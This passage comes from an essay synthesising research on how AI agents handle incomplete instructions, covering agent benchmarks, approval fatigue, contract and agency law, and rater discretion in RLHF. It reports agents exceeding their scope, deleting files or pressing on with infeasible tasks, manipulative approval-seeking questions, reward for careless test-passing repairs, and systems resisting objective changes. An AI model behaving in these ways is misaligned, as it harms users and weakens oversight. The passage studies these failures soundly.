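How much harm a mistake could do had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs where the damage would be contained, and in 64.0 percent where it would spread to other people and be impossible to undo. Only the wording signalled how serious the damage would be, so some agents may have missed it, although a person who noticed the phrase "in production" would usually slow down.

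Claude Code with Haiku asked more often as the action became less clear, rising from 30.2 percent of runs when the action was fully clear to 33.9 and then 63.1 percent, but it asked in only 49.6 percent at the vaguest level. The paper suggests that an agent that sees five old files can ask which one the user means, whereas a vague intention gives it nothing specific to ask about. If so, "grow this company" is a hard case, because it identifies the company well enough but leaves nearly everything about the action open.

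How often an agent asks also depends on its harness. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in the Codex harness but in only 10.5 percent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after writing a plan or doing a trial run. The paper tentatively attributes this to Codex's explicit tool for asking the user. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap, with agents asking in 26.6 percent of incomplete tasks in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. People who buy agent software probably don't know that their choice affects how often it will consult them.

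### What an answer is worth

Pu and colleagues tested five models on LHAW, a set of 285 incomplete requests made from three existing collections of tasks. The agents could ask about the missing details, and a second language model, which had the original request, played the user and answered their questions.

On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks in which agents must find and use outside tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task at least once in three attempts when requests were complete. With details removed, it solved 47 percent without asking questions and 78 percent when it could ask. The gain was much smaller on simulated office work, where asking raised its score from 31.8 to 38.9 percent. Even with complete requests, it solved only 61.5 percent of those tasks.

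The models differed in how often they asked questions. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of runs and raised its score from 69 to 91 percent. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of runs and made one of the largest gains, but its gain per question was only about half that of the other models. Whether a user prefers GPT-5.2 might depend on how much time they have to answer questions.

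Agents can adjust how many questions they ask if someone tells them how available the user is. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help. It asked 266 questions over 300 runs and raised its average progress score by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points, or about 0.13 per question. The 142 extra questions it asked the available user added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each. This difference is consistent with the agent asking the executive only its most useful questions.

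Asking about constraints also helped far more in LHAW than in AM-Bench's estimates. When Pu and colleagues removed a constraint from the MCP-Atlas tasks, asking raised the share that Opus 4.5 solved from 36.7 to 77.5 percent. The difference may arise because the two groups use the word "constraint" differently. In LHAW, a constraint is typically a detail the agent needs to produce the right result, such as what makes someone a "top" customer. In AM-Bench, it is a limit on what the agent may do while completing the task. An agent that has to list the top customers will probably notice that it doesn't know how to rank them, but nothing similar prompts it to consider whether it may open a file.

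### Good answers to a different question

An agent that doesn't ask can still produce convincing work. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026) tested three research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with little supervision. To learn what people omit from their requests, the researchers collected the questions that three junior scientists asked such an agent over two weeks. The scientists most often left out the scope of the question, the correct technical terms, or what they wanted from the answer. The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks.

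When all these details were removed, the reports scored 25.8 to 64.8 percent lower when graded against the original question. The agents asked for clarification in only 0.2 to 18.1 percent of those runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark. For the two agents that cited sources, the share of citations that supported the text did not change significantly.

One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The paper warns that people who rely on such answers, in medicine for example, may draw conclusions that don't apply to their situation.

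An agent can also state its assumptions and carry on, which takes less of the user's time than a question. In three of four conditions in this study, though, scores fell more when the agent stated assumptions than when it showed no sign of noticing a gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful, since the agents may have done so mainly when the gap was large. A stated assumption also gives the user something to correct.

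Sometimes an agent notices the problem and goes ahead anyway. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines et al., 2025) tested nine models on 90 desktop computer tasks for what it calls *blind goal-directedness*, pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. In one task, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contained two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name without reading it and deleted all the files.

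On average, the models showed this tendency in 80.8 percent of tasks. In the 30 tasks built around ambiguity, they showed it in 74.0 percent and completed the unwanted action in 42.6 percent. In another task, a model identified that a 20,000-gigabyte partition would not fit on a 54-gigabyte disk, but continued because the user had asked for it.

These percentages don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced it. All nine models also date from 2025 or earlier. Instructions helped somewhat. Telling the model to pause and reflect before each step lowered the rate from 63.3 to 21.1 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4 to 44.4 percent for GPT-4.1.

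### What the tests can't measure

These tests score agents against one correct specification, so an agent may occasionally choose a defensible alternative and get no credit, as *Coding Agents Are Guessing* acknowledges. Pu and colleagues studied only requests with missing information, not those with several valid readings.

The clearest example of this gap is their simulated user, which answers questions about the details the researchers removed and tells the agent to use its best judgment on everything else. Suppose an agent working for the founder asked the simulated user whether she would give up control of the company for faster growth. If she had never considered the matter, the original request would contain no answer, so the simulated user would tell the agent to decide for itself. A benchmark built this way can measure how well agents recover preferences that users have but didn't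 state, but not what agents do when users haven't formed a preference.

The research-agent study may count some preferences as unstated when the scientists had not yet formed them. It compared the junior scientists' initial questions with their final ones, and in 176 of 203 pairs the final question contained something new. The study treats this as information the scientists left out at first. But they wrote the final question after reading at least one report, which may have helped them decide what they wanted to know. The paper notes that people may not yet clearly understand what information they need.

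The tasks are short, too. AM-Bench stops each run after five minutes, the desktop tests allow 15 steps, and the research agents can use their tools at most 15 times. LHAW includes longer work, but each task is still a single assignment with a result that software can check. None of these tests includes anything like growing a company over years, when early decisions limit later ones and the founder may change her mind.

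### Approval by habit

A more cautious system could ask before every important step, as many coding agents do unless the user turns this off. But people may stop reading the questions. According to *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of its requests for permission and presents the product's automatic mode as a response to approval fatigue.

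The 93 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 70 of them for actions the user wouldn't want. A user who reads everything rejects those 70 and approves 93 percent. A user who reads nothing and rejects 7 percent at random also approves 93 percent, but stops only about five of the 70 unwanted actions. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests they reject.

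The difference affects whether a question is worth asking. In the example with an expected loss of 30, an attentive founder's answer easily justifies the loss of 5 from asking. If she rejects only 7 percent of proposals, whatever they contain, asking for her approval avoids at most 2.1 of the expected loss, so the system would do better to find another safeguard.

Each trivial question may also make her less attentive to the next one. If the system asks her to approve a brochure's typeface on Monday and forty similar things by Thursday, she may approve a sale of shares on Friday without reading the request. The simple rule doesn't account for this because it treats the burden of each question as separate. A better rule would count some of her reduced attention to the share sale as part of the burden of asking about the typeface.

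*Coding Agents Are Guessing* recommends keeping people involved where an agent can change systems that many others depend on. The tested agents exceeded their scope in about 60 to 77 percent of runs on such systems, compared with at most 38 percent elsewhere. The paper describes full autonomy as reasonable for tasks that affect a single contained object. It also proposes that the operating system block certain destructive commands or require outside confirmation, which would work even if the model did not ask.

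### Questions the principal can't judge

An attentive principal may still not know the answer. Suppose the system asks the founder whether to raise money with a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares later. She may know exactly how much independence she wants to keep but not whether the note would preserve it.

In the same example, if she picks the option that suits her only 70 percent of the time, her answer is no more reliable than the system's own guess, so asking her doesn't improve the choice. If asking subtracts 5 from the value of the outcome, it is better than guessing only when she is right more than 75 percent of the time. The same problem affects some permissions in AM-Bench, because a user who approves access to a "readiness profile" may not know that it contains private account details.

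The system can help by asking about consequences instead of methods. For example, she can answer "Would you accept owning less than half of the company in five years?" without knowing any finance. But to ask it, the system has to decide which consequences to mention and which forecast to use. It might leave out that the note would also let her raise everyone's pay, or that the forecast depends on one large customer.

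### Questions that shape the answer

The wording of a question matters most when the founder hasn't formed a view. Suppose the system thinks she is equally likely to put growth first or control first. It tells her that a fund is offering enough money to double the company's growth, and asks whether to accept. If she says yes, and the system assumes that 90 percent of growth-first founders and 20 percent of control-first founders would say the same, it becomes 82 percent confident that she puts growth first.

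But most people with no settled view might also say yes to a question that mentions only the benefits. Suppose the system starts with three equally likely possibilities, including that she is undecided, and assumes that 90 percent of undecided founders would say yes. After her answer, growth-first and undecided are equally likely, at 45 percent each. Her yes was weak evidence of a settled preference, and the system in the first example was confident only because it had left out the possibility that she was undecided.

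The system could then ask again and mention that the fund could overrule her. Suppose 80 percent of growth-first founders would still say yes, compared with 10 percent of undecided founders and 5 percent of control-first founders. A second yes would raise the chance that she puts growth first to about 88 percent. A no would make it about 69 percent likely that she is undecided, and the system should then give her time to think rather than act on her latest answer.

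These percentages are invented, and the second question has a drawback of its own. Asking also assumes that the system is trying to find out what the founder thinks. A system trained to win approval might learn to word its questions so that the founder says yes, and its records would then show that she had agreed to everything. She would be more likely to notice what the question left out if someone with no stake in the sale, such as her accountant, explained the offer to her first.

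## Can law, custom and professional roles fill the gaps?

A new manager at the founder's company wouldn't need to ask her whether to pay suppliers on time or keep customers' details private, because law, custom and his job settle many things she never mentions. An AI system that could rely on the same background would have fewer questions to ask.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) makes this case with the example of a robot that carries boxes across a room. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, so it knocks over a vase that appears in its path. A worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if her contract never mentioned vases. Her contract has *implied terms*, which come from outside the document. If she broke the vase, her employer might charge her for it or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably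 feel ashamed.

Implied terms protect her as well. She can expect a court to read the contract as requiring care with the furniture, but not as requiring her to finish the job after her employer has locked her out. Because both sides can predict roughly how a neutral outsider would fill a gap, they can reasonably sign a contract that leaves many gaps.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI will need the same outside support. A system would have to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful and count this against them. One simple way to write the idea is:

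score of plan π = task reward − w × P(the community would condemn π)

Here w is the weight the system gives to condemnation. They consider programming in a fixed list of norms as impossible as writing a complete contract, so the system has to work out the norms of the place it is in. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, perhaps nobody will care about the vase. But if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods, they may care a great deal.

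### Why contracts have gaps

A *complete contingent contract* would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the main reasons for such gaps with reasons why designers give AI systems imperfect objectives.

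| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | Nobody thinks of the hurricane | Nobody foresees a side effect |
| Cost | Drafting another clause takes too much work | Engineers decide not to cover a rare case |
| No way to check or implement it | A court couldn't verify what happened | No known training method would work |
| Better information later | The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the objective |
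| A better-informed outsider | The parties leave the point to a court | Designers leave the point to a third party |
| Strategy | One side keeps quiet to protect private information | Designers hide some information from the system to improve its training |

The last three reasons make a gap deliberate. The founder may have left out layoffs because she wants to see the spring sales figures first, or because she doesn't want her staff to find a written instruction about them. If she is waiting for the figures, a system that dismisses ten people in January has misunderstood her, even if its guess about what she would want is excellent, because she was keeping the decision for later.

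Leaving out a measurable target can also be wise. Holmström and Milgrom showed that rewarding one task draws effort away from others that are harder to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. By the same reasoning, the founder might do better without a sales target if she also cares about things she can't measure, such as customer goodwill.

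### Where AI systems differ from employees

Employees have their own interests, so economists study how to pay them so that they serve their employer's interests. An AI system in principle shares its designer's goal, because the designer sets it. But the system pursues the objective it was given, and where this differs from what people want, either side can gain at the other's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system *weakly strategic*, even if it isn't plotting against anyone. They also consider *strongly strategic* systems, which might manipulate people or resist changes to their objectives.

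The means of enforcing implied terms are harder to transfer to AI. Fines, dismissal and exclusion work on people because people need money, work and company. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that these penalties seem difficult to apply to AI, and look instead to how people internalise them. Young children protest when someone breaks the rules of a game they have just learned, and adults feel guilty when they only imagine being judged. Engineers could build a rough counterpart by having the system assign a loss to any action it predicts people would condemn. This loss is the second term in the formula above.

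Language models have since made the reading part much easier. Current models have learned from huge amounts of text about law and manners and can readily explain why one shouldn't break a vase, but they don't always act on this knowledge. In AM-Bench, when the constraints were unclear, agents obeyed the rules in fewer than half of their runs.

### Choosing a default

Courts fill many gaps in contracts with *default rules*, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. A *majoritarian default* is the term most parties would have chosen. In 1989, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts sometimes have reason to use a *penalty default* instead. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) explains that a penalty default fills the gap with a term that at least one party dislikes, which gives that party a reason to reveal information by agreeing on a different term.

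The usual illustration of a penalty default is an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers who would make a new one. The court didn't make the carrier pay for the lost profits, since he had no reason to know that the mill had no spare. This gives the next miller a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. Boardman notes that scholars still argue about which legal rules, if any, are penalty defaults.

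Suppose the founder's system takes on no new debt by default. If 70 of 100 founders would choose this anyway, the other 30 have to speak up to change it. With the opposite default, 70 would have to speak up, so the majoritarian default means 40 fewer founders have to do so.

But founders who don't know about the default won't speak up. Suppose none of them do, and a founder loses 50 from an unwanted loan but only 5 from missing a useful one. If 20 of the 100 object to debt, a system that borrows by default causes losses of 20 × 50 = 1,000, while one that doesn't borrow causes losses of 80 × 5 = 400. With these numbers, not borrowing is the better default whenever more than about 9 percent of founders object to debt. So the default most people would choose can be the wrong one when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other.

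For a founder who wants to borrow, the same rule works as a penalty default, because she has to say so before the system can take out a loan. A harsher version would stop the system from spending anything until she named a budget. Almost nobody wants that, so founders would quickly name one. American sales law has a similar rule. Courts will usually fill in a reasonable price if the contract omits it, but they generally won't enforce a contract that doesn't state a quantity.

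A penalty default is especially useful when the founder hasn't formed a preference, because it gives her a reason to form one while her money is still in the bank. But it can fail if she is in a hurry and replies "borrow whatever you need", lifting the restriction without thinking about debt.

Sometimes the system has more information than the people instructing it. For example, it may detect that a loan agreement would let the bank block a later sale of the borrowing company. A default rule could treat a loan as unauthorised if the system didn't point out such a condition. This rule works as a penalty only if the system's objective includes the resulting loss or the company that operates the system bears it.

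For some gaps, no default is more efficient than another. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, points out that a price mainly divides money between the parties, so when a contract omits it, no single price is best for both together. He explores filling such gaps with the terms the parties would have reached given their bargaining power. If growth brings in an extra million dollars and nobody has agreed how to share it, a rule like this would give most of it to the founder because her employees have less power, so people who object to that division will also object to the default.

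Defaults also have to suit many different situations. According to Schwartz and Scott's *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, courts have created few default rules that commercial parties accept, and most of these work without knowledge of the trade. To apply the market damages rule, for example, a court needs only the contract price and the market price. A "no new debt" rule is just as easy to apply, but it would suit a consultancy much better than a shipping line.

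### What a job adds

The law of agency goes further than general defaults because an agent's authority depends on the job. An agent with authority to do a task usually has *implied authority* to do what is reasonably necessary for it, or what agents in that position normally do. Someone hired to run a shop can order stock and call a plumber without asking, but can't sell the building.

This doctrine would let the founder's system advertise, make ordinary purchases and perhaps hire a salesperson. It would not let the system sell 60 percent of her company, even though the sale would achieve the goal and break no universal prohibition. Like a quantilizer, the doctrine favours what people in that position usually do, so it offers little help when a goal calls for something unusual.

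Many agents are also *fiduciaries*, whom the law holds to a higher standard because somebody has trusted them with money or power. The duty of loyalty forbids them to serve themselves or a third party at the principal's expense. A system with this duty couldn't steer the founder towards its developer's cloud service when a rival offered her a better deal. The duty of care requires reasonable skill and attention, so the system also couldn't sign a lease without checking the terms.

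In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) proposes using such legal standards in the instructions. In his running example, a client asks an AI adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it makes extremely risky investments. The designers then tell it to maximise the probability that she retires with a comfortable minimum, and it makes her rich, but in assets she can't sell without the price collapsing. Each correction covers only the last failure, whereas a reference to fiduciary duty brings in a large body of legal decisions about what it means to look after someone else's money.

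Standards are vaguer than rules, but rules may be less definite than they look. Nay describes an experiment in which 52 programmers separately automated simple speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets.

Nay built thousands of questions from US court opinions on fiduciary duty to test whether language models could apply the standard. OpenAI's newest model at the time answered 78 percent correctly, its predecessor 73 percent, and a model from 2020 27 percent, which was worse than guessing. Today's models would probably do better. But the test measures whether a model can recognise what a court would say about a situation, not how the model would handle a client's savings.

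Fiduciary duties also mainly protect the principal. Nay imagines an adviser that tries to make its client richer by betting that certain shares will fall and then causing a plane crash that lowers their price. Criminal law forbids that plan, but loyalty to the founder would do little to protect the town if the system found a legal way to move the factory abroad.

### How much freedom company law leaves directors

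The duties of company directors are probably the closest legal model for the instruction "grow this company", and they leave a great deal open. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members. They must have regard to employees, suppliers, the community and the environment, but the Act doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. In the United States, under the *business judgment rule*, courts rarely ask whether a decision was good if the directors were properly informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest.

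A 1968 case shows how much discretion the law can leave to the people who run a company. Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs baseball team, refused to install lights for night games, although other teams drew bigger crowds at night. He thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect on the neighbourhood. A shareholder sued, but an Illinois court declined to interfere because nobody had shown fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest, and it would have had no more reason to stop him if he had installed the lights.

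A system told to meet a director's legal duties could therefore expand abroad or stay local, and keep everyone's job or close the factory. The law clearly gives these decisions to directors. Judges leave the choice to them partly because they doubt they would choose better, and shareholders can replace directors who choose badly. In many countries, a few decisions, such as a merger, also need the shareholders' approval. On that model, the system would refer the fund's offer to the founder and decide most of the other open points itself.

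### Do the norms ever run out?

Legal philosophers have argued about how to fill such gaps since the 1960s, mostly in relation to judges. Hart's *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, argues that law depends on ordinary people being able to recognise what a general rule covers without further direction, which they usually can. A ban on vehicles in the park plainly covers a lorry, but it is less clear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges *open texture*. Where it leaves a case unsettled, a judge has to choose, and in doing so makes a little new law.

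Bix, in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, argues that Hart was mainly making a policy argument rather than a claim about the vagueness of words. On this reading, courts could apply rules rigidly, but they should leave room for judgment in situations that nobody foresaw. Engineers have the same choice, since they could build a system that applies "no new debt" literally even when a one-day overdraft would save the company.

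A rule isn't optional just because people can use discretion in unusual cases. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* describes Hart's view that a legal rule can bind even though nobody can list all its exceptions. For example, a manager who opens a colleague's private letter because smoke is coming out of it still shouldn't open private letters in ordinary cases.

Ronald Dworkin replied that judges use principles as well as rules. His best-known example is a New York case from 1889, in which a young man murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The rules on wills didn't exclude murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Unlike rules, principles have weight, and a judge has to balance them against each other. According to *Judicial Discretion and the Concept of Law* (1976), Dworkin held that principles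 also bind judges. If so, judges still have to work out what the law requires when the rules don't settle a case.

A follower of Hart could accept that the court used a principle and still say that it reached outside the law to do so. MIT OpenCourseWare presents the dispute as a choice between these two ways of making room for principles. (Dworkin also changed his criticisms considerably between 1967 and 1986, as Shapiro points out, so this is only the early version.)

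Suppose the founder tells her system to act "as a good manager would", and the fund makes its offer. On Hart's view, the phrase settles easy cases, such as paying wages on time, but may not settle how to respond to the offer. A system that recognised this would report that its instructions did not answer the question, and treat any further step as a decision for which somebody must be accountable. On Dworkin's view, the system should keep reasoning. It might find that good managers leave fundamental changes to the owner, and that people who built a company together owe each other some loyalty. It would then look for the decision that best fits and justifies the practice of good management as a whole, and that decision could be correct even if others disagreed.

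Dworkin's approach makes better use of what managers already know, but an AI system convinced that every case has a right answer may never notice that it should ask for guidance. If two careful systems look for the best interpretation and reach opposite conclusions about the fund, the founder is in much the same position as if each had simply chosen. Even people who are certain that justice has an answer may not know what it is. Stone (2026) writes in *Democratic Defaults* that contracting parties usually have considerable latitude because of moral uncertainty about what justice between them requires.

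### How often do interpreters disagree?

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured this for AI interpreters. They took 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its model Claude and reworded them as rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Using 5,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, they had five open-source language models judge, yes or no, whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule.

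For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For two rules, one on equal treatment and one on desiring only humanity's benefit, the figure was above 85 percent.

The researchers used *entropy* to measure how evenly the judges split. If a share p of them say yes, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they divide equally. One dissenter among five gives about 0.72.

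They then tried to reduce the disagreement in two ways. First, they gave every judge the same method of interpretation, chosen from twelve adapted from American legal practice. A judge might have to read the rule narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose. They tested this on the five rules with the most disagreement. Judges with no prescribed method had the highest or nearly the highest entropy on all five, so a shared method usually helped, but which one worked depended on the rule. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve methods did more good than harm.

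A shared method may also fail to address the source of the disagreement. When a single model applied different methods to the rule on equal treatment, it almost always reached the same verdict, with an entropy of at most 0.029. Yet this was one of the two rules on which the five models disagreed most. Most of that disagreement seems to come from differences between the models rather than the choice of method, much as two judges who both call themselves textualists can read the same statute differently.

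The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model judged each conversation once with each of twelve methods, while a second model proposed new wordings. The table paraphrases the five chosen rules and their best revisions.

| Original rule | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture and cruelty | 0.265 | Don't promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family and property | 0.345 | Don't infringe them | 0.096 |
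| Respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | Include nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.016 |

An entropy of 0.413 is about what would result if, in every conversation, one verdict in twelve differed from the rest. An entropy of 0.033 corresponds to one such differing verdict in every twelve or thirteen conversations.

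Much of this agreement may have come from the revised rules requiring less. A strict reader could say that a soup recipe breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, while a lenient reader would let it pass. Both would agree that the recipe doesn't promote torture. Three of the five revisions replace a duty to act with a prohibition, which is easier to judge but gives less direction.

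Most of the seven people who checked the revisions thought the versions in the table largely kept the original meaning. Other revisions went badly wrong. One method turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every reply include an original song or rhyme promoting good behaviour, which is easy to check but loses the rule's purpose. The founder would make the same mistake if she replaced "grow responsibly" with "dismiss no more than two people a year", which is clear but leaves out most of what she meant. As He and colleagues acknowledge, greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its maker's intent.

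The numbers reflect both real ambiguity and ordinary mistakes by the judges, which were fairly small models and gave no reasons. Everyday chats are also odd test cases for rules about humanity's future. Still, the results show that a clearly written principle can leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it.

### From judging to acting

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on *hermeneutics*, the theory of how people understand texts, and especially on Hans-Georg Gadamer. On this view, people work out part of what a principle means as they apply it. They have to judge which facts matter, how broadly to read the principle, and how much weight it has against others. Applying a principle to a new case can also change how people understand it, as when the founder learns what she means by a good manager by watching one handle a crisis.

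Adding more principles won't remove the need for interpretation, because the system would have to interpret those too. Razeghi wants the system's judgments to be open to review, with a record of why it let one principle override another, like the reasons a court gives for its decision. The argument is philosophical and doesn't establish how often interpretation is difficult, and an instruction such as "pay suppliers on time" usually needs very little.

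Razeghi adds a point about testing that applies to the experiments by He and colleagues. Their judges assessed replies that other systems had already written. In real work, a system decides for itself whether to ask, refuse or go ahead, and a test with fixed replies can't show what it would choose. Let R be the average loss from misaligned behaviour, on a scale from 0 to L. Razeghi shows that

|R in use − R in the test| ≤ 2L × TV

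TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of the test replies and that of the system's own replies. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. A system could correctly grade a hundred written plans for the founder's company and still sign a loan agreement that none of those plans contained.

Early interpretations also affect later ones. If the system decides in its first week that "growth" means sales, it will collect sales data and hire salespeople, and by the summer sales will seem like the natural measure of success.

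### Norms made for people

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress how much norms vary. In most American states, a company can generally dismiss an employee without giving a reason. In Germany, a firm of the founder's size needs a reason that a court would accept. If she has staff in both countries, the system can follow each country's law, but her staff may still disagree about what a decent employer does. "What the community would condemn" then depends on which community the system consults.

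Customs also rely on the human limits that have let founders leave so much unsaid. Customers like a salesperson who remembers their children's names, but she can do this for perhaps fifty of them. An AI system could gather the family news, health worries and money troubles of fifty thousand customers from public posts and mention a relevant detail in every call.

The formula for implied terms works badly for actions people have never considered. The system may correctly predict that people have no settled view and put the chance of condemnation close to zero, which makes the plan look as safe as one everybody approves of. Norms can take years to form through repeated dealings and discussion, while the system may finish the job in a week. Under a more cautious version, the system would treat the absence of a norm as a reason to check with someone.

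Widespread use of AI systems could also change the customs they are supposed to follow, because implied authority depends partly on what agents usually do. If ten thousand companies' systems start gathering news about customers' families in the same month, the practice will soon be usual, and systems that later rely on custom for guidance will treat it as allowed.

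## What decides when nobody is asked?

The founder is on a long flight, and her system has to choose between two suppliers. No law or custom favours either, and her emails don't suggest a preference. If the system is a language model, its training has still made one choice more likely than the other, even though its developers have never heard of her company.

### How training fills a gap

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. If most of the business plans in that text rely on advertising, the model will tend to propose advertising. Developers then adjust it with the help of *raters*, people who read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer y a score r(y) that predicts their choices:

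P(rater prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Let λ be the strength of this penalty. If the training reached its optimum, the result for any two answers would be

new odds of a over b = old odds × (odds that a rater prefers a)^(1/λ)

Suppose a model asked to cure sickle-cell disease originally proposes specialist hospitals nine times as often as newborn testing. If raters split evenly between the two plans, their odds are 1, so the ratio learned from the training text stays at nine to one. But if 70 percent of raters prefer newborn testing and λ is 0.1, the odds in its favour become (1/9) × (7/3)¹⁰, or about 530 to 1. These numbers are invented, and real training may stop well short of the optimum, but they show how a moderate majority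 among raters can lead the model to almost never propose the plan that 30 percent of them preferred.

Developers also train agents on tasks that software can check, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, and reward them for finishing. Unless the check also covers how the agent did the work, a careless repair gets the same reward as a careful one. Each time someone uses the model, the prompt and the harness further change which choices it is likely to make, and the harness also affects how often it asks questions.

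Experiments show that raters' choices shape reward models and that prompts change a model's answers. It is less clear how closely a finished model reproduces its raters' priorities.

### How much do principles leave to the rater?

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much freedom raters have, drawing on the legal debate between Hart and Dworkin. When a rater compares two answers, each principle on a list can favour one, favour the other or be indifferent. The principles are in *consensus* if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other, which leaves the rater nothing to decide. They are in *conflict* if two of them favour different answers. For a medical question, "take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "see a doctor" better follows a rule about referring people to experts, so the rater has to decide which principle matters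 more. If every principle is *indifferent*, the rater can choose either answer for any reason or none.

The researchers applied this to two public collections of rated answers, using 2,354 test pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither collection comes with a complete list of principles, so they took 21 from the Collective Constitutional AI project, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair better followed each principle, if either did.

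Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs, so the raters had to decide which principle took priority in those pairs. They also had a free choice wherever no principle favored either option. In both collections, each of the 21 principles favored neither option in more than half of the pairs.

Buyl and colleagues call a rater's choice *arbitrary* if it goes against a consensus of the principles. Human raters did this in 28.9 percent of consensus pairs in Anthropic's collection and 14.4 percent in PKU's, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. "Arbitrary" may be too harsh a word. The raters did not work from this list of principles, and a consensus can rest on just one of them when the other 20 favor neither option, so some raters may have had good reasons that the list omits. Anthropic largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful.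 Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI chose raters partly for their agreement with its researchers.

When two principles conflict, the *supremacy* of one over the other is how often the rater sides with it. The researchers converted these rates into a *priority* for each principle, much as chess ratings convert wins and losses into a score. If one principle's priority is 1 higher than another's, the rater is expected to side with it σ(1), or about 73 percent, of the time. In Anthropic's collection, no principle won every conflict. Rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty had the highest priorities, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech had low ones, which fits the collection's focus on avoiding harm.

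Finally, *discrepancy* is the share of pairs of principles that two rankings put in opposite orders. It is 0 percent for identical rankings, 100 percent for reversed ones and about 50 percent for unrelated ones. The table shows how far each model's ranking differed from the human raters' ranking.

| Model | Anthropic's collection (%) | PKU's collection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 14.3 | 15.9 |
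| Mistral reward model | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3 8B, before and after training | 69.0, 71.2 | 51.3, 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B, before and after training | 39.1, 43.9 | 42.3, 48.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8 | 16.1 |

The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well, but training two language models with them brought neither closer to those priorities. The test may be partly responsible, because the researchers asked each language model which of two answers was better and did not examine what it would write. Llama also went against the consensus in about two thirds of the relevant pairs in Anthropic's collection, which is worse than chance, so it may have been bad at comparing answers. Both language models were small, and larger developers may transfer raters' priorities more successfully.

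### Where models disagree

Developers also write long documents, often called *model specs*, that describe how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that such documents don't settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that no answer could satisfy without trading one value against the other. It then wrote two more versions in which the user leaned towards one side. After removing failures, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests and selected a varied set of 300,000.

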